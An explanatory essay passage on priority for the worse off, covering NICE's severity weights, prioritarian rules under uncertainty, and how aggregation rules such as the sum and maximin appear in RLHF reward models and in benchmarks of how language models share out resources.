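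NICE's method can do the same, because it considers only future health. An 85-year-old who will lose 3.8 of 4 expected QALYs gets a weight of 1.7, while a 20-year-old who will lose 13 of 23 gets 1.2. The totals are low because NICE gives less weight to years further in the future. Yet the 20-year-old has had far fewer years of life and may never reach 85.

NICE used past appraisals to set the weights and cut-offs so that the average weight per decision would match the average under the end-of-life rule. It did not derive the weights from a view about how much priority the sick deserve. In 2024, NICE reported that the average had stayed very close to the historical figure, as planned. The government defends this approach in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Treatments*, arguing that higher spending on severe conditions would otherwise reduce care for other patients.

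But a fixed average doesn't determine who should get the extra weight. Giving 10% of decisions a weight of 1.7 produces the same average as giving 35% of them a weight of 1.2. *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, from the health economics research organization OHE, criticizes NICE for barely explaining how it chose the cut-offs or whether they match what the public wants.

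ABPI, the drug industry's trade association, wants NICE to go further. Its *Understanding medicines access* calls for lower cut-offs and an end to the fixed average. ABPI's members would profit from both changes, but it has a point that the public's values should help determine the weights. In September 2024, NICE's board kept the weights unchanged and promised more research on public preferences, which ABPI's *UK missing opportunity to unlock medicines for severe conditions* says would take more than two years.

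Public preferences may depend on how much people know about the alternatives. When NICE held a public dialogue on the weights, very few participants realized at first that paying for a new medicine means giving up other care. Once they learned this, many took a more qualified view of giving extra weight to severe illness.

NICE doesn't know which care the health service gives up to fund a new medicine, so it can't weight the losses as it weights the gains. Suppose a medicine gives severely ill patients 10 QALYs, which count as 17 at a weight of 1.7, and other patients lose 15. The weighted gain exceeds the loss if none of the patients who lose out are severely ill. But if 5 of the 15 lost QALYs would have gone to people who also qualify for the 1.7 weight, the weighted loss is 18.5, and the medicine does more harm than good by NICE's own standard.

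A change in how NICE measures health could also change who qualifies for extra weight. NICE uses a set of values to convert answers to a questionnaire about symptoms and daily activities into a quality-of-life score. In 2026 it consulted on adopting a new set of values, and it commissioned a study of how this would affect patients' estimated losses and the number of decisions that qualify. Unless NICE also adjusts the cut-offs, some patients could gain or lose the extra weight without any change in their health.

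## Priority to the worse off when outcomes are uncertain, from 1967

NICE works with average benefits. A medicine that adds an average of 5 QALYs per patient may add 10 for half of them and none for the rest, and doctors often can't tell in advance who will benefit. Almost every policy involves this kind of uncertainty, but the priority-weighted rule described so far ranks only outcomes in which everyone's level of wellbeing is known. When outcomes are uncertain, a planner can apply the weights either to each person's expected wellbeing (the ex ante approach) or to the levels people may end up with (the ex post approach).

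### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond raised the problem in 1967 as an objection to Harsanyi's theorem. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate it with one kidney and two patients who need it equally. Many people think the doctor should toss a coin instead of just giving the kidney to one of them. But either way, only one patient gets the kidney, and the outcome is equally good whichever patient it is, so on Harsanyi's premises the toss adds no value. Diamond thought it had value because it gives both patients a "fair shake".

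John Broome replies that unfair treatment is part of the outcome. If the doctor gives Ann the kidney without a toss, Bob ends up without a kidney and unfairly treated, which is worse than losing a fair toss. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but point out that someone still has to describe the outcomes in a way that avoids contradictions.

Peter Hammond objected that the preference for tossing never ends. Once the coin has landed in Ann's favour, another toss would again be fairer than giving her the kidney. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered in 1992 that a decision may depend on the past, so one toss is enough.

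In *Assessing risky social decisions*, Fleurbaey (2006) questions whether the coin toss improves anything. Suppose a device already carries the winner's name. An impartial planner who reads the name doesn't mind whether it is Ann's or Bob's, so covering it can't make the situation better. A coin is like the covered device because the way it is thrown already determines who wins. This is a good argument that the toss doesn't improve the outcome, but tossing still prevents the doctor from favouring a friend.

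Bradley and Stefánsson explore another defence of the toss, which is that a 50% chance of a kidney may be worth more to a patient than half the value of the kidney. If the chance is worth 0.6 of a kidney to each patient, the toss is worth 1.2 in total, compared with 1 for giving the kidney to either patient outright. Even someone who just adds up the value of people's prospects should then toss the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson find that rank-weighted theories of risk such as Buchak's rarely support this, and prefer a theory in which people can care about chances in themselves.

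### Three ways to extend the rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three main ways to score a gamble. The ex post rule transforms each level in each possible outcome, adds up the results, and then takes the expectation:

the sum, over all outcomes s, of p(s) × [g(w₁ in s) + … + g(wₙ in s)]

where p(s) is the probability of outcome s. The ex ante rule takes each person's expected wellbeing before transforming anything:

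g(expected w₁) + … + g(expected wₙ)

The third rule finds the equally distributed equivalent of each possible outcome and takes the expectation of those levels.

Fleurbaey compares three lotteries for Ann and Bob, in which success gives a person a level of 1 and failure a level of 0. The table shows the lotteries' scores, using the square root as the transformation.

| Lottery | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Sum | Ex post | Ex ante | Expected equivalent |
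|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann wins | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Ann or Bob wins | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.25 |
| Both or neither win | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.5 |

Intuitively, each lottery is better than the one above it. Tossing for the prize gives Bob a chance, and having both win or both lose keeps those chances and avoids an unequal outcome. None of the rules gives this full ranking. The ex ante rule gives weight only to the fair chance, and the expected equivalent only to the shared outcome. The ex post rule, like the sum, ranks all three equally.

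Ben-Porath and colleagues suggested in 1997 that planners combine an ex ante and an ex post score. If we convert the ex ante scores into equivalent levels, they become 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5. Averaging these with the last column gives 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5, which matches the intuitive order.

### Better for everyone, but worse however the coin lands

Suppose one plan uses a coin toss to decide whether Carlie ends up at 80 and Dave at 20, or the other way round. A second plan puts both at 50 for certain. Each person's expected wellbeing is 50 under either plan, so the ex ante rule ranks the plans equally. The ex post rule ranks the second plan higher, by 14.14 to 13.42. The expected equivalent also ranks it higher, because an outcome of 80 and 20 is only as good as one with both people at 45.

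Now lower the certain levels from 50 to 49. Two plausible conditions then conflict:

- State dominance requires that a plan be better if its outcome is better whatever happens. With square roots, (49, 49) is better than both (80, 20) and (20, 80), so the certain plan must be better.
- Ex ante Pareto, one of Harsanyi's premises, favours a plan that is better for everyone. If expected wellbeing measures how good a gamble is for a person, the coin toss is better for both Carlie and Dave, by 50 to 49, so the toss must be better.

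No extension of the priority-weighted rule to uncertain outcomes can satisfy both conditions. If the priority is weaker, the same conflict arises with a guaranteed level closer to 50. The sum rule avoids the conflict because it ranks (80, 20) above (49, 49), so both conditions favour the toss.

The mixture of ex ante and ex post scores violates both conditions. It values the toss at 47.5, halfway between 50 and 45. It therefore ranks 49 each for certain above the toss, although the toss is better for everyone in expectation. It also ranks the toss above 46 each for certain, although 46 each is better however the coin lands.

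The ex ante rule has a further problem if the planner can still change course after the toss. Before the toss, the rule favours tossing over a certain 49 for each person. If Carlie wins, she is at 80 and Dave is at 20. No uncertainty remains, so the rule now favours switching to 49 each. The same happens if Dave wins. A planner who applies the rule both before and after the toss therefore always ends up with 49 each, which is worse for both people in expectation than keeping the result of the toss. But if Carlie wins, keeping the result means leaving Dave at 20 because of a chance he no longer has.

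Matthew Adler chooses state dominance and the ex post rule. Voorhoeve (2013) explains the argument in *Matthew D. Adler*, a review of Adler's book on policy evaluation. If a planner knows she would choose the certain plan with full information, she should choose it now. Carlie and Dave agree on the toss only because they don't know who will lose. The argument is persuasive, since one of them would object as soon as they knew how the coin would land.

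### One patient with two possible futures

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, object to prioritarianism with cases that affect only one person. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and doctors must choose a treatment before they know which.

| Treatment | Level if severe | Level if slight | Expected level | Expected square root |
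|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.323 |
| For the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.288 |

Treating for the slight impairment gives Anandi the higher expected wellbeing, but the ex post rule favours treating for the severe one whenever α is above about 0.38. Even the modest priority in Layard and Oparina's survey therefore leads to this choice. Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that the doctors would have a good justification for treating for the slight impairment, because they could tell Anandi that they did the best they could for her.

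In a contrasting case without uncertainty, Bernard will develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one, and the doctors can raise either Bernard's wellbeing from 2 to 4 or Chimwala's from 7 to 10. The ex post rule favours Bernard, as it must whenever it favours treating Anandi for the severe impairment. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that the cases differ morally, because Anandi's possible loss comes with a chance of a larger gain for her, whereas Chimwala's gain does nothing for Bernard.

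Adler's argument from full information doesn't help here. As Voorhoeve points out for a similar case, the planner doesn't know what she would choose if she knew more, because each treatment is better in one of the two possible futures.

The ex ante rule avoids the objection by ranking the treatment with the higher expected level first. The expected equivalent does the same if Anandi is the only person in the world, but not if there are enough other people. With three strangers at level 9, whom the treatment doesn't affect, it ranks treating for the severe impairment higher, by 8.02 to 8.01. The expected equivalent therefore violates separability.

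### Parfit's replies

Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, accepts that we may have to do what is worse for someone in expectation. Suppose Tom is equally likely to be at 10 or 80. We can arrange to raise him either to 20 if he is badly off or to 91 if he is well off. The second plan gives Tom the higher expected level, 50.5 against 50, but Parfit would choose the first.

Parfit then adds Ted, who faces the same gamble as Tom but will have the opposite luck, so exactly one of them will be badly off. Otsuka agrees that here we should help whoever is badly off. Yet Tom's prospects are the same as before. If he turns out to be badly off and we haven't helped him, we can't answer his complaint in the two-person case by pointing to his higher expected wellbeing. Parfit asks why we could answer it that way when Tom is alone.

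Otsuka and Voorhoeve can say that Tom's claim now competes with that of someone better off, which is the difference they consider important. Parfit's example makes that difference look surprisingly small, but doesn't show that it is irrelevant.

Parfit also argues that we should be more cautious when choosing for others than they need to be when choosing for themselves. If the patient can tell us what she wants, we may have reason to respect her wishes instead. In *Prioritarianism: A (Pluralist) Defence*, Agmon and Hitchens (2019) similarly hold that autonomy explains why one-person cases differ. The appeal to autonomy works well for a conscious patient, but Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection assumes that the doctors don't know what she would prefer.

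Parfit imagines two hells to test whether priority matters apart from inequality. In one, 15 people each suffer agony for 100 years. In the other, a billion people each suffer it for a minute. The second contains more total suffering, about 1,900 years against 1,500, but the first seems worse. Neither contains any inequality, so only priority for the worse off appears to explain why. The example is good evidence that very bad lives matter especially, but someone could accept that and still think Anandi's doctors should maximize her expected wellbeing.

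Parfit proposes giving priority both to people with low levels of wellbeing and to people with poor prospects. Suppose Jack and Jill will both live to 70 unless we take a gamble. In one version, the gamble affects only Jack, who has an even chance of living to 90 or 60. In another, Jill has an even chance of living to 90, and Jack has an even chance of living only to 60.

The two gambles have the same possible outcomes apart from the names, so the ex post rule treats them alike. But life expectancies are 75 for Jack and 70 for Jill in the first case, and 65 for Jack and 80 for Jill in the second. Parfit can therefore say there is less reason to take the gamble when Jack bears the risk for Jill's benefit. His view also supports Diamond's coin toss, because the toss improves the prospects of the person who would otherwise have no chance.

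In *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, Otsuka replies that the combined view still goes wrong when a gamble is only slightly better for one person. He adapts Nagel's choice between city and suburb so that there is only one child, a teenager with an even chance of developing a severe disability, whose aunt must decide where the family moves. The suburb offers the teenager slightly higher expected wellbeing, and Otsuka argues that the aunt may choose it, whereas Parfit's view would require her to choose the city.

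With a larger difference in expectations, the combined view can give Otsuka's answer. If we add the ex ante and ex post square-root scores for Anandi, treating for the slight impairment scores higher, 4.74 to 4.67. The result depends on how much weight each score gets, which Parfit doesn't settle.

### Priority only where people's interests conflict

Adler and Holtug (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, suggest that the ex post rule is for resolving conflicts between people, so it doesn't apply to Anandi. The doctors can then maximize her expected wellbeing and still treat Bernard before Chimwala. Williams (2012), in *The Priority View Bites the Dust?*, makes a similar proposal.

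The restriction is attractive, but it can produce a circular ranking. The following example adapts one of Voorhoeve's, with two people and a fair coin:

| Policy | Heads (Arthur, Bob) | Tails (Arthur, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80, 80 | 80, 80 |
| Arthur's gamble | 100, 80 | 61, 80 |
| Split gamble | 80, 100 | 61, 80 |

Arthur's gamble affects only Arthur and raises his expected level to 80.5, so it is better than the safe policy. The split gamble sets Arthur's possible loss against Bob's possible gain, so the ex post rule applies, and with square roots it ranks the safe policy higher. The choice between the two gambles also involves a conflict, because if the coin lands heads, Arthur does better in one and Bob does better in the other. The ex post rule therefore applies again, and it ranks the two gambles equally. So Arthur's gamble is better than the safe policy, which is better than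 the split gamble, which is as good as Arthur's gamble.

A planner could break the circle by ranking Arthur's gamble above the split gamble. Voorhoeve thinks Arthur's gamble is easier to justify. But the two gambles have equally good outcomes however the coin lands, so this ranking would give more weight to the distribution of chances than the ex post rule allows.

Holtug also defends the ex post rule in one-person cases directly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a child called Friedrich may have a bad life or a good one, and a benefit would give him 5 units of wellbeing either way. Holtug finds it plausible that the benefit matters more if the life is bad. This supports giving Anandi the treatment for the severe impairment, though readers who want the doctors to act purely in her interests will disagree.

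Holtug also answers that we should judge an act by its actual result. On this view, Anandi should get the treatment for whichever impairment she will develop. That removes the conflict with her interests, but the doctors still need a separate method for deciding before they know which impairment it will be.

### Whether expected wellbeing measures a person's interest

The objection also assumes that treating for the slight impairment is better for Anandi because it has the higher expected level. This assumption is Bernoulli's Hypothesis, which Broome discussed in connection with Harsanyi's theorem. Someone who rejects the hypothesis can say that reasonable concern for Anandi's own future involves some caution.

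If the square root gives the right degree of caution, treating for the severe impairment is better for Anandi, by 2.323 to 2.288. The ex post rule with square roots then agrees with her interests and satisfies both state dominance and ex ante Pareto. The sum rule conflicts with her interests, because it favours the treatment with the higher expected level, which is worse for her.

This is a prioritarian's best reply, but it works fully only if caution for one person and priority between people follow the same curve. Most of Cooper and colleagues' UK participants treated the two differently, showing more caution about policies for society than about their own lives. A planner who adopted both attitudes would still sometimes choose a policy that gives everyone worse prospects.

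Otsuka defends the hypothesis by basing the measure of wellbeing on what an ideally rational, self-interested person would prefer under risk. If Anandi would rationally prefer an even chance of 4 or 7 to an even chance of 2 or 10, those numbers do not measure her wellbeing correctly. On this view, we can't stipulate her levels of wellbeing before asking about her attitude to risk. Prioritarians therefore need a measure of wellbeing that doesn't rely on gambles.

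### What the planner accepts by choosing an order

A planner who transforms wellbeing before taking the expectation judges policies by how well off people may end up. She must sometimes choose a policy that gives everyone lower expected wellbeing, and she can't value a fair chance in itself. If she instead transforms each person's expected wellbeing, she judges policies by people's prospects, and must regard a fair coin toss that leaves one person at 80 and another at 20 as no worse than a certain 50 for both.

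The difference matters for rescues. Fleurbaey discusses Thomas Schelling's 1968 observation that people will spend more to save identified victims than to prevent a larger number of deaths among people they can't identify. Suppose ten trapped miners each have a 90% chance of dying, and a rescue would lower it to 50%, saving four lives on average. A safety measure that costs the same would lower the risk of death by 5 in a million for each of a million other people, saving five lives on average. Suppose also that people who die early have a lifetime wellbeing of 20, those who survive have 80, and the million people's initial risk is very small.

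With square roots, the ex post rule favours the safety measure by 22.4 to 17.9, because every death prevented counts equally. The ex ante rule favours the rescue by 19.7 to 16.8, because the miners' prospects are much worse. But if a test revealed which five of the million would otherwise die, saving them would count for 22.4 under the ex ante rule too, and that rule would then favour the safety measure. Someone who uses the ex ante rule must therefore accept that identifying the victims can change which policy is better, even if the number who would die stays the same.

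The expected equivalent treats risks that everyone shares differently from risks that leave some people better off than others. If a whole population faced Anandi's choice and everyone had the same luck, this rule would choose an even chance of 2 or 10 because it gives higher expected wellbeing. The ex post rule would choose an even chance of 4 or 7. Fleurbaey justifies the expected equivalent by arguing that a planner often knows how many people a policy will harm without knowing who they are, but knows no more than anyone else about a risk that everyone shares.

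This rule can also rank a chance of disaster above a smaller certain loss. In the example of Ann and Bob, it ranks an even chance that both fail above the certainty that one does. If failure means death, many people would accept one certain death to avoid an even chance of two. The ex ante rule also ranks the shared risk higher, and the ex post rule ranks the two options equally, so none of the three rules supports this wish to avoid catastrophes.

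## The rules as objectives for automated systems, from the late 2010s to 2026

Designers train a machine-learning system to raise a number. If the system affects many people, the designers need an aggregation rule to combine its effects on each person into that number. But the rule is often applied to something other than wellbeing, such as predictions of which chatbot reply someone prefers or counts of tasks received, and results about those are weak evidence of whose life goes better.

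### From the sum to rank weights

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns a policy, a way of choosing actions that brings the most reward. According to *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026), fairness in this field gained attention with a 2017 paper by Jabbari and colleagues, which used a single reward. By 2020, researchers were training systems on several rewards at once, such as one for each user, and combining them with rank weights.

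The sum is still a common starting point, sometimes for technical reasons. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) uses it partly because existing privacy methods handle sums well, and acknowledges that it ignores distribution. Maximin is also used, usually to compare groups. Under the version in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a decision rule satisfies maximin only if no other possible rule would give the worst-off group higher expected utility. Like Rawls's comparison of social groups, this can overlook a very badly off person in a group that does well on average.

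Siddique and colleagues apply a rank-weighted rule to each user's expected total reward, which is the ex ante approach. Suppose a system can give 10 units to only one of two users. With a weight of ⅔ on the worse-off user and ⅓ on the better-off one, either choice scores 3.33. Tossing a coin gives both users an expected 5 units and scores 5, so a random policy can count as fairer than any fixed one. The users' totals will roughly even out if the system tosses the coin every day, but a single toss still scores 5 even though it leaves one user with nothing.

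Siddique and colleagues also let the policy track what each user has received so far, so it can favour those who have fallen behind. This improves users' actual totals more than a single coin toss does. In tests in three domains, their methods found fairer policies than existing methods did.

### What one pooled reward model maximizes

Developers of chatbots often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to give each reply a score, r, that predicts their choices:

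probability of preferring reply 1 to reply 2 = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

This formula is called the Bradley-Terry model. The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it replied before this training.

Since everyone's ratings go into one pool, the score can be read as the raters' average utility, and the training as an application of the sum rule, if all raters want the same thing and differ only by random noise. This reading is also nearly correct if they disagree mildly. Suppose reply 1 is better than reply 2 by 0.4 for half of the raters and worse by 0.2 for the other half. The average difference is 0.1, and the pooled model's estimate is 0.098.

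Scores from a model fitted to pooled comparisons cannot be read as average utility when some people care much more than others. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example with two types of rater. A reply is better than the alternative by 1 for 70% of raters and worse by 10 for the other 30%. The average is −2.3, so the reply is worse under the sum rule. But the first group chooses it 73% of the time and the second almost never, so it is chosen in about 51% of comparisons and the pooled model gives it a slightly positive score.

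The strength of the minority's preference is lost because someone who already rejects a reply nearly every time can't show a stronger dislike through their choices. Aouad and colleagues prove that, for one standard distribution of data, the pooled model gives more weight to people whose choices are less predictable, so people with the strongest preferences get the least weight.

Their own method trains the reward model to predict only which reply most people choose. In simulations based on real users, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But the method assumes that utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. It would also fail in the example, because 51% of choices there favour the wrong reply. No method can recover average utility from such data in every case.

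Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that when there are more than two possible replies, pooled training without the penalty for drifting from the original model selects the winner of a Borda count, in which each rater gives a reply one point for every reply they rank below it. Luce and Raiffa's objection to counting the options in between therefore also applies to pooled training. Even if only 51% of people prefer one of two replies, a chatbot trained this way always produces that one.

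### Maximin over groups of raters

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replaced the pooled score with maximin over groups of raters. They look for the policy that maximizes

(the lowest average reward of any group) − β × (distance from the original model)

where β sets the size of the penalty. The training works as follows:

1. Start with several reward models. Assign each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, refit each model to its own raters, and repeat until the groups settle.
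2. Find the group with the lowest average reward under the current chatbot.
3. Adjust the chatbot to raise that group's reward, then return to step 2.

In a small experiment with the language model GPT-2, 80% of the simulated feedback favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on one pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while maximin training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

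A larger experiment used the model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a pooled reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices correctly but only 42% of the minority's. The chatbot trained on it beat the original model in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. Training with maximin raised these win rates to 57.5% and 60%.

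These results provide little evidence about the usual objection to maximin, which concerns harder cases where a tiny gain for the worst-off group would mean large losses for everyone else. A review can be both positive and short, and in the larger experiment the majority lost nothing when the minority gained.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap among 60 simulated raters who each preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single pooled model correctly predicted 56% of choices in the best-served group and about 40% in the worst-served. Separate models for each group raised these figures to 64% and 73%. They call the best-served group the majority, but each style had 20 raters, so the result is weak evidence about what happens to minorities.

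Later work looked for cheaper and less extreme methods. *MPO* (2025) criticizes MaxMin-RLHF for unstable training and for the computing cost of several reward models. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use a formula that includes both the sum and maximin:

(a₁r₁ᵖ + … + aₘrₘᵖ)^(1/p)

where r₁ to rₘ are the rewards for different objectives or groups, a₁ to aₘ are weights that add up to 1, and p is at most 1. With equal weights, this is Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent, with p equal to 1 − α.

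Developers can use the same curve to decide whose feedback to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers developers who can afford human labels for only some comparisons and let an AI guess the rest. Each person's "utility" measures how accurately the training labels describe their preferences. One of the paper's main settings adds 0.5 to everyone's utility and corresponds to an α of 6, so a small improvement for someone with a utility of 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.9.

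That setting also gives double weight to a chosen group. In it, chatbots trained on AI guesses were less accurate than those trained on correct labels, and using human labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap. The test used synthetic preferences. Even with real people, a high score would mean only that developers had recorded someone's preferences correctly, not that the chatbot satisfied them or that the person was well off.

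### Rewards without a common scale

Maximin over rewards has a more basic difficulty, because we can't tell from preference data which group has the lowest reward. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 5 to all of one group's rewards leaves every predicted choice unchanged but can change which reply maximin selects, as adding 5 to Maya's numbers did earlier. We can't find out which set of numbers is right by collecting more comparisons.

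Xiong and Singh deal with this by assuming a known baseline policy that earns the same average reward on every objective. When the rewards belong to groups of people, this means assuming that the baseline serves every group equally well, but designers often want to find out whether it does.

The sum doesn't depend on such shifts, but it needs a common unit, and the model's unit comes from the randomness in people's choices. If someone picks one reply over another 88% of the time, the model assigns a difference of 2 between the replies. If someone else picks it 99% of the time, the difference is 4.6. The second person may care more about the choice, or may just read more carefully.

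### Choosing among gains and losses

In August 2026, a group at MIT and Harvard proposed working directly with what each person gains or loses from a system's decisions. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, define a person's gain on a question with two options as

(how much better the first option is for them) × (probability that the system picks it − ½)

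and average this over all the questions the system will face. A gain of zero means that the person does as well as if the system tossed a coin every time.

For example, suppose the first of two options is better for Maya by 4 and worse for Leo by 2. The total is highest if the system always picks the first option, in which case Maya gains 2 and Leo loses 1 compared with a coin toss. If a designer also requires that nobody lose more than 0.5, the system picks the first option 75% of the time, so Maya gains 1 and Leo loses 0.5. If nobody may lose anything, the system has to toss a coin. Maximin also leads to a coin toss here, because the two people want opposite things.

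With many questions, the system can decide in Leo's favor on those he cares about most. Each question contributes separately to people's averages, so finding the highest total that keeps everyone at or above their floor is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve efficiently. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects. In the example with a limit of 0.5, Leo's losses effectively count double. Setting the floor at the highest level that everyone can reach gives maximin.

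The method assumes that people's utilities are weighted sums of a fixed list of features. For kidney patients, these include years of life gained and years spent waiting. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the weights from people's choices in four existing datasets:

| Data | What people chose between | Answers predicted correctly | Total gain lost by following a random rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | two patients | 87.8% | 15.7% |
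| Food donation | two recipients | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Chatbot replies | two replies | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Trolley problems | two groups to save | 60.1% | 41.8% |

The last column compares the sum rule with answering each question as a randomly chosen rater would. People mostly agreed about the direction of their preferences on kidneys and food, and disagreed more on chatbots and trolley problems. The figures for trolley problems are unreliable because the fitted utilities predicted new answers poorly. By one measure, their error was 1.0, compared with 0.69 for giving every option a 50% chance.

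Among the 2,387 raters in the chatbot data, some did worse under the sum rule, pooled RLHF and the random-rater method than they would have if decisions had been made by coin toss. Floors limited or prevented this, but lowered the average gain. Most of that reduction came from a few raters who would otherwise have fallen below the floor, and removing one of them from the data would have helped everyone else. One person can similarly absorb a budget under maximin, although these raters absorbed influence over decisions.

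All these gains and losses are those of the people who answered the questions. The kidney data record what respondents wanted to happen to imaginary patients, and the food data come from 19 people involved with a charity, 412 Food Rescue. A floor for every respondent therefore protects respondents' moral opinions but not the worst-off patient, whose wellbeing would have to enter the formula separately.

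### How language models share out benefits

Researchers have also tested which rules existing language models seem to follow. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (October 2025), Shi, Ma and colleagues had 20 models allocate work among 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of varying ability. Each of the 63 test cases had 50 tasks, either mathematics problems or questions that required combining several facts. After every task, the allocating model received feedback on how efficient and how equal its choices had been.

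The benchmark measures efficiency as the number of correct answers relative to the amount of text they required, and equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient received. The overall score is the product of the two.

| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (ranked first) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5-High (ranked last) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
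| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Whoever has been most efficient | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models had a strong utilitarian tendency, putting efficiency first even when this caused severe inequality. An equality score of 0.415 would result if about five of the 12 recipients shared all the work and the rest got none. Limiting the length of the models' answers made allocations more unequal, while threats and temptations made them more equal but less efficient.

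The models clearly distributed tasks unequally, but "utilitarian" is a doubtful description, because many of them seem to have been poor at allocating tasks rather than maximising the sum. The most efficient model scored 69.5, far below the 122.2 achieved by a simple rule that favoured recipients with good records. GPT-5-High was only slightly more efficient than a rule of choosing whoever had received the fewest tasks, and its distribution was far less equal. Random choice had a higher overall score than 15 of the 20 models.

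The benchmark also treats the number of tasks a recipient gets as its welfare. A utilitarian who accepted this measure would add up the tasks, and that total depends little on who receives them. The efficient allocators maximized the group's output, so the results don't show how these models would trade one person's wellbeing against another's.

In August 2026, *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* reported a different result from earlier tests. When four principles of medical ethics conflicted, all 11 models put justice first, ahead of principles such as benefiting patients and avoiding harm. The justice they favoured was most often equal distribution of resources, and less often distribution according to need. Equal resources may leave the sickest patients worst off, as in Sen's example of the disabled person, so this isn't priority for people with low wellbeing either.

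In *Fair Like Us?* (September 2026), Han, Hosseini and colleagues asked models to judge their own shares. In a typical question, four pirates divide ten items and the model is told how much it values its share. They compared the models' answers with those of 150 people who had faced the same questions. Models usually accepted a share if they valued nobody else's more, but they were less willing than people to accept shares that met only weaker standards of fairness. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model tested, agreed with the matching human answer 61% of the time.

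The models also almost never accepted a swap that would help another pirate at their own expense, though people sometimes did. But a model that applies a strict standard of fairness to its own share could still be careless when dividing things among others, which is a different task.

### One false report among ten people

An automated system usually has to rely on what people report about themselves. Suppose ten people are all at wellbeing level 5, and the system has ten units of resources to give them, each of which raises one person by one level. If everyone reports their level honestly, every rule that favours the worse off gives each person one unit.

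If one person falsely reports being at level 1, they gain nothing under the sum rule, which doesn't depend on reported levels. Under the square-root rule, the liar's weight becomes √5, or about 2.2, times everyone else's, so the others get nothing until the liar's reported level reaches 5. Maximin has the same result. With a threshold at 4, only the liar has a claim until their reported level reaches 4.

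The rules differ more if the liar also takes more resources to help. The table shows how many of the 10 units the liar receives. The threshold rule gives absolute priority below a wellbeing level of 4 and adds up wellbeing above it. I assume the system splits resources equally whenever a rule is indifferent.

| Rule | Reports level 1 | Reports level 1 and costs three times as much to help | Reports level 5 but claims double the benefit from each unit |
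|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.0 | 0 | 10 |
| Square root (α = ½) | 4.6 | 0 | 8.0 |
| α = 2 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| Maximin | 4.6 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Threshold at 4 | 3.7 | 9 | 10 |

In the middle column, the square-root rule gives the liar nothing because a weight 2.2 times as high doesn't make up for a cost three times as high.

The last column shows the lie that works when the system maximizes the sum. Someone who claims to benefit twice as much from each unit gets the whole budget, like a small utility monster. Under maximin this lie backfires, because the system calculates that half a unit is enough to keep the person level with the others. A person gains there by understating the benefit, and someone who reports half the true benefit gets 1.8 units instead of 1.

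These figures assume that the system adds each benefit to the level the liar first reported. If the system collects a new report after every unit and the liar keeps reporting 1, the liar gets all 10 units in the first column under every rule except the sum. A designer therefore has a reason to prefer strong priority for the worse off if they can verify only levels, and weak priority if they can verify only benefits.

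### Misreporting in preference-based training

Raters who train a chatbot compare replies instead of stating levels, but they can still misrepresent what they want. In the example with Maya and Leo, the first option is worse for Leo by 2. If the system maximizes the sum, Leo can claim that it is worse by 5, and the system will switch to the second option. If the system instead guarantees that nobody loses more than 0.5, he can claim a loss of 3, and the system will pick the first option 67% of the time instead of 75%.

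Economists call a method strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that following a random rater on each question is strategyproof, because it uses only which option people prefer and not how strongly they prefer it. It therefore also ignores real differences in what people have at stake. In this example, it picks each option half the time and achieves none of the gain in the total that the sum rule would. In principle, the loss can be almost complete in large populations too, though it was between 16% and 42% in the four datasets.

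They also prove that ordinary pooled RLHF has the same average effect as following a randomly chosen rater if raters answer consistently, the training questions match those the system later faces, and the system picks options with the frequencies its reward model predicts. Under these conditions, raters gain nothing by lying about their preferences.

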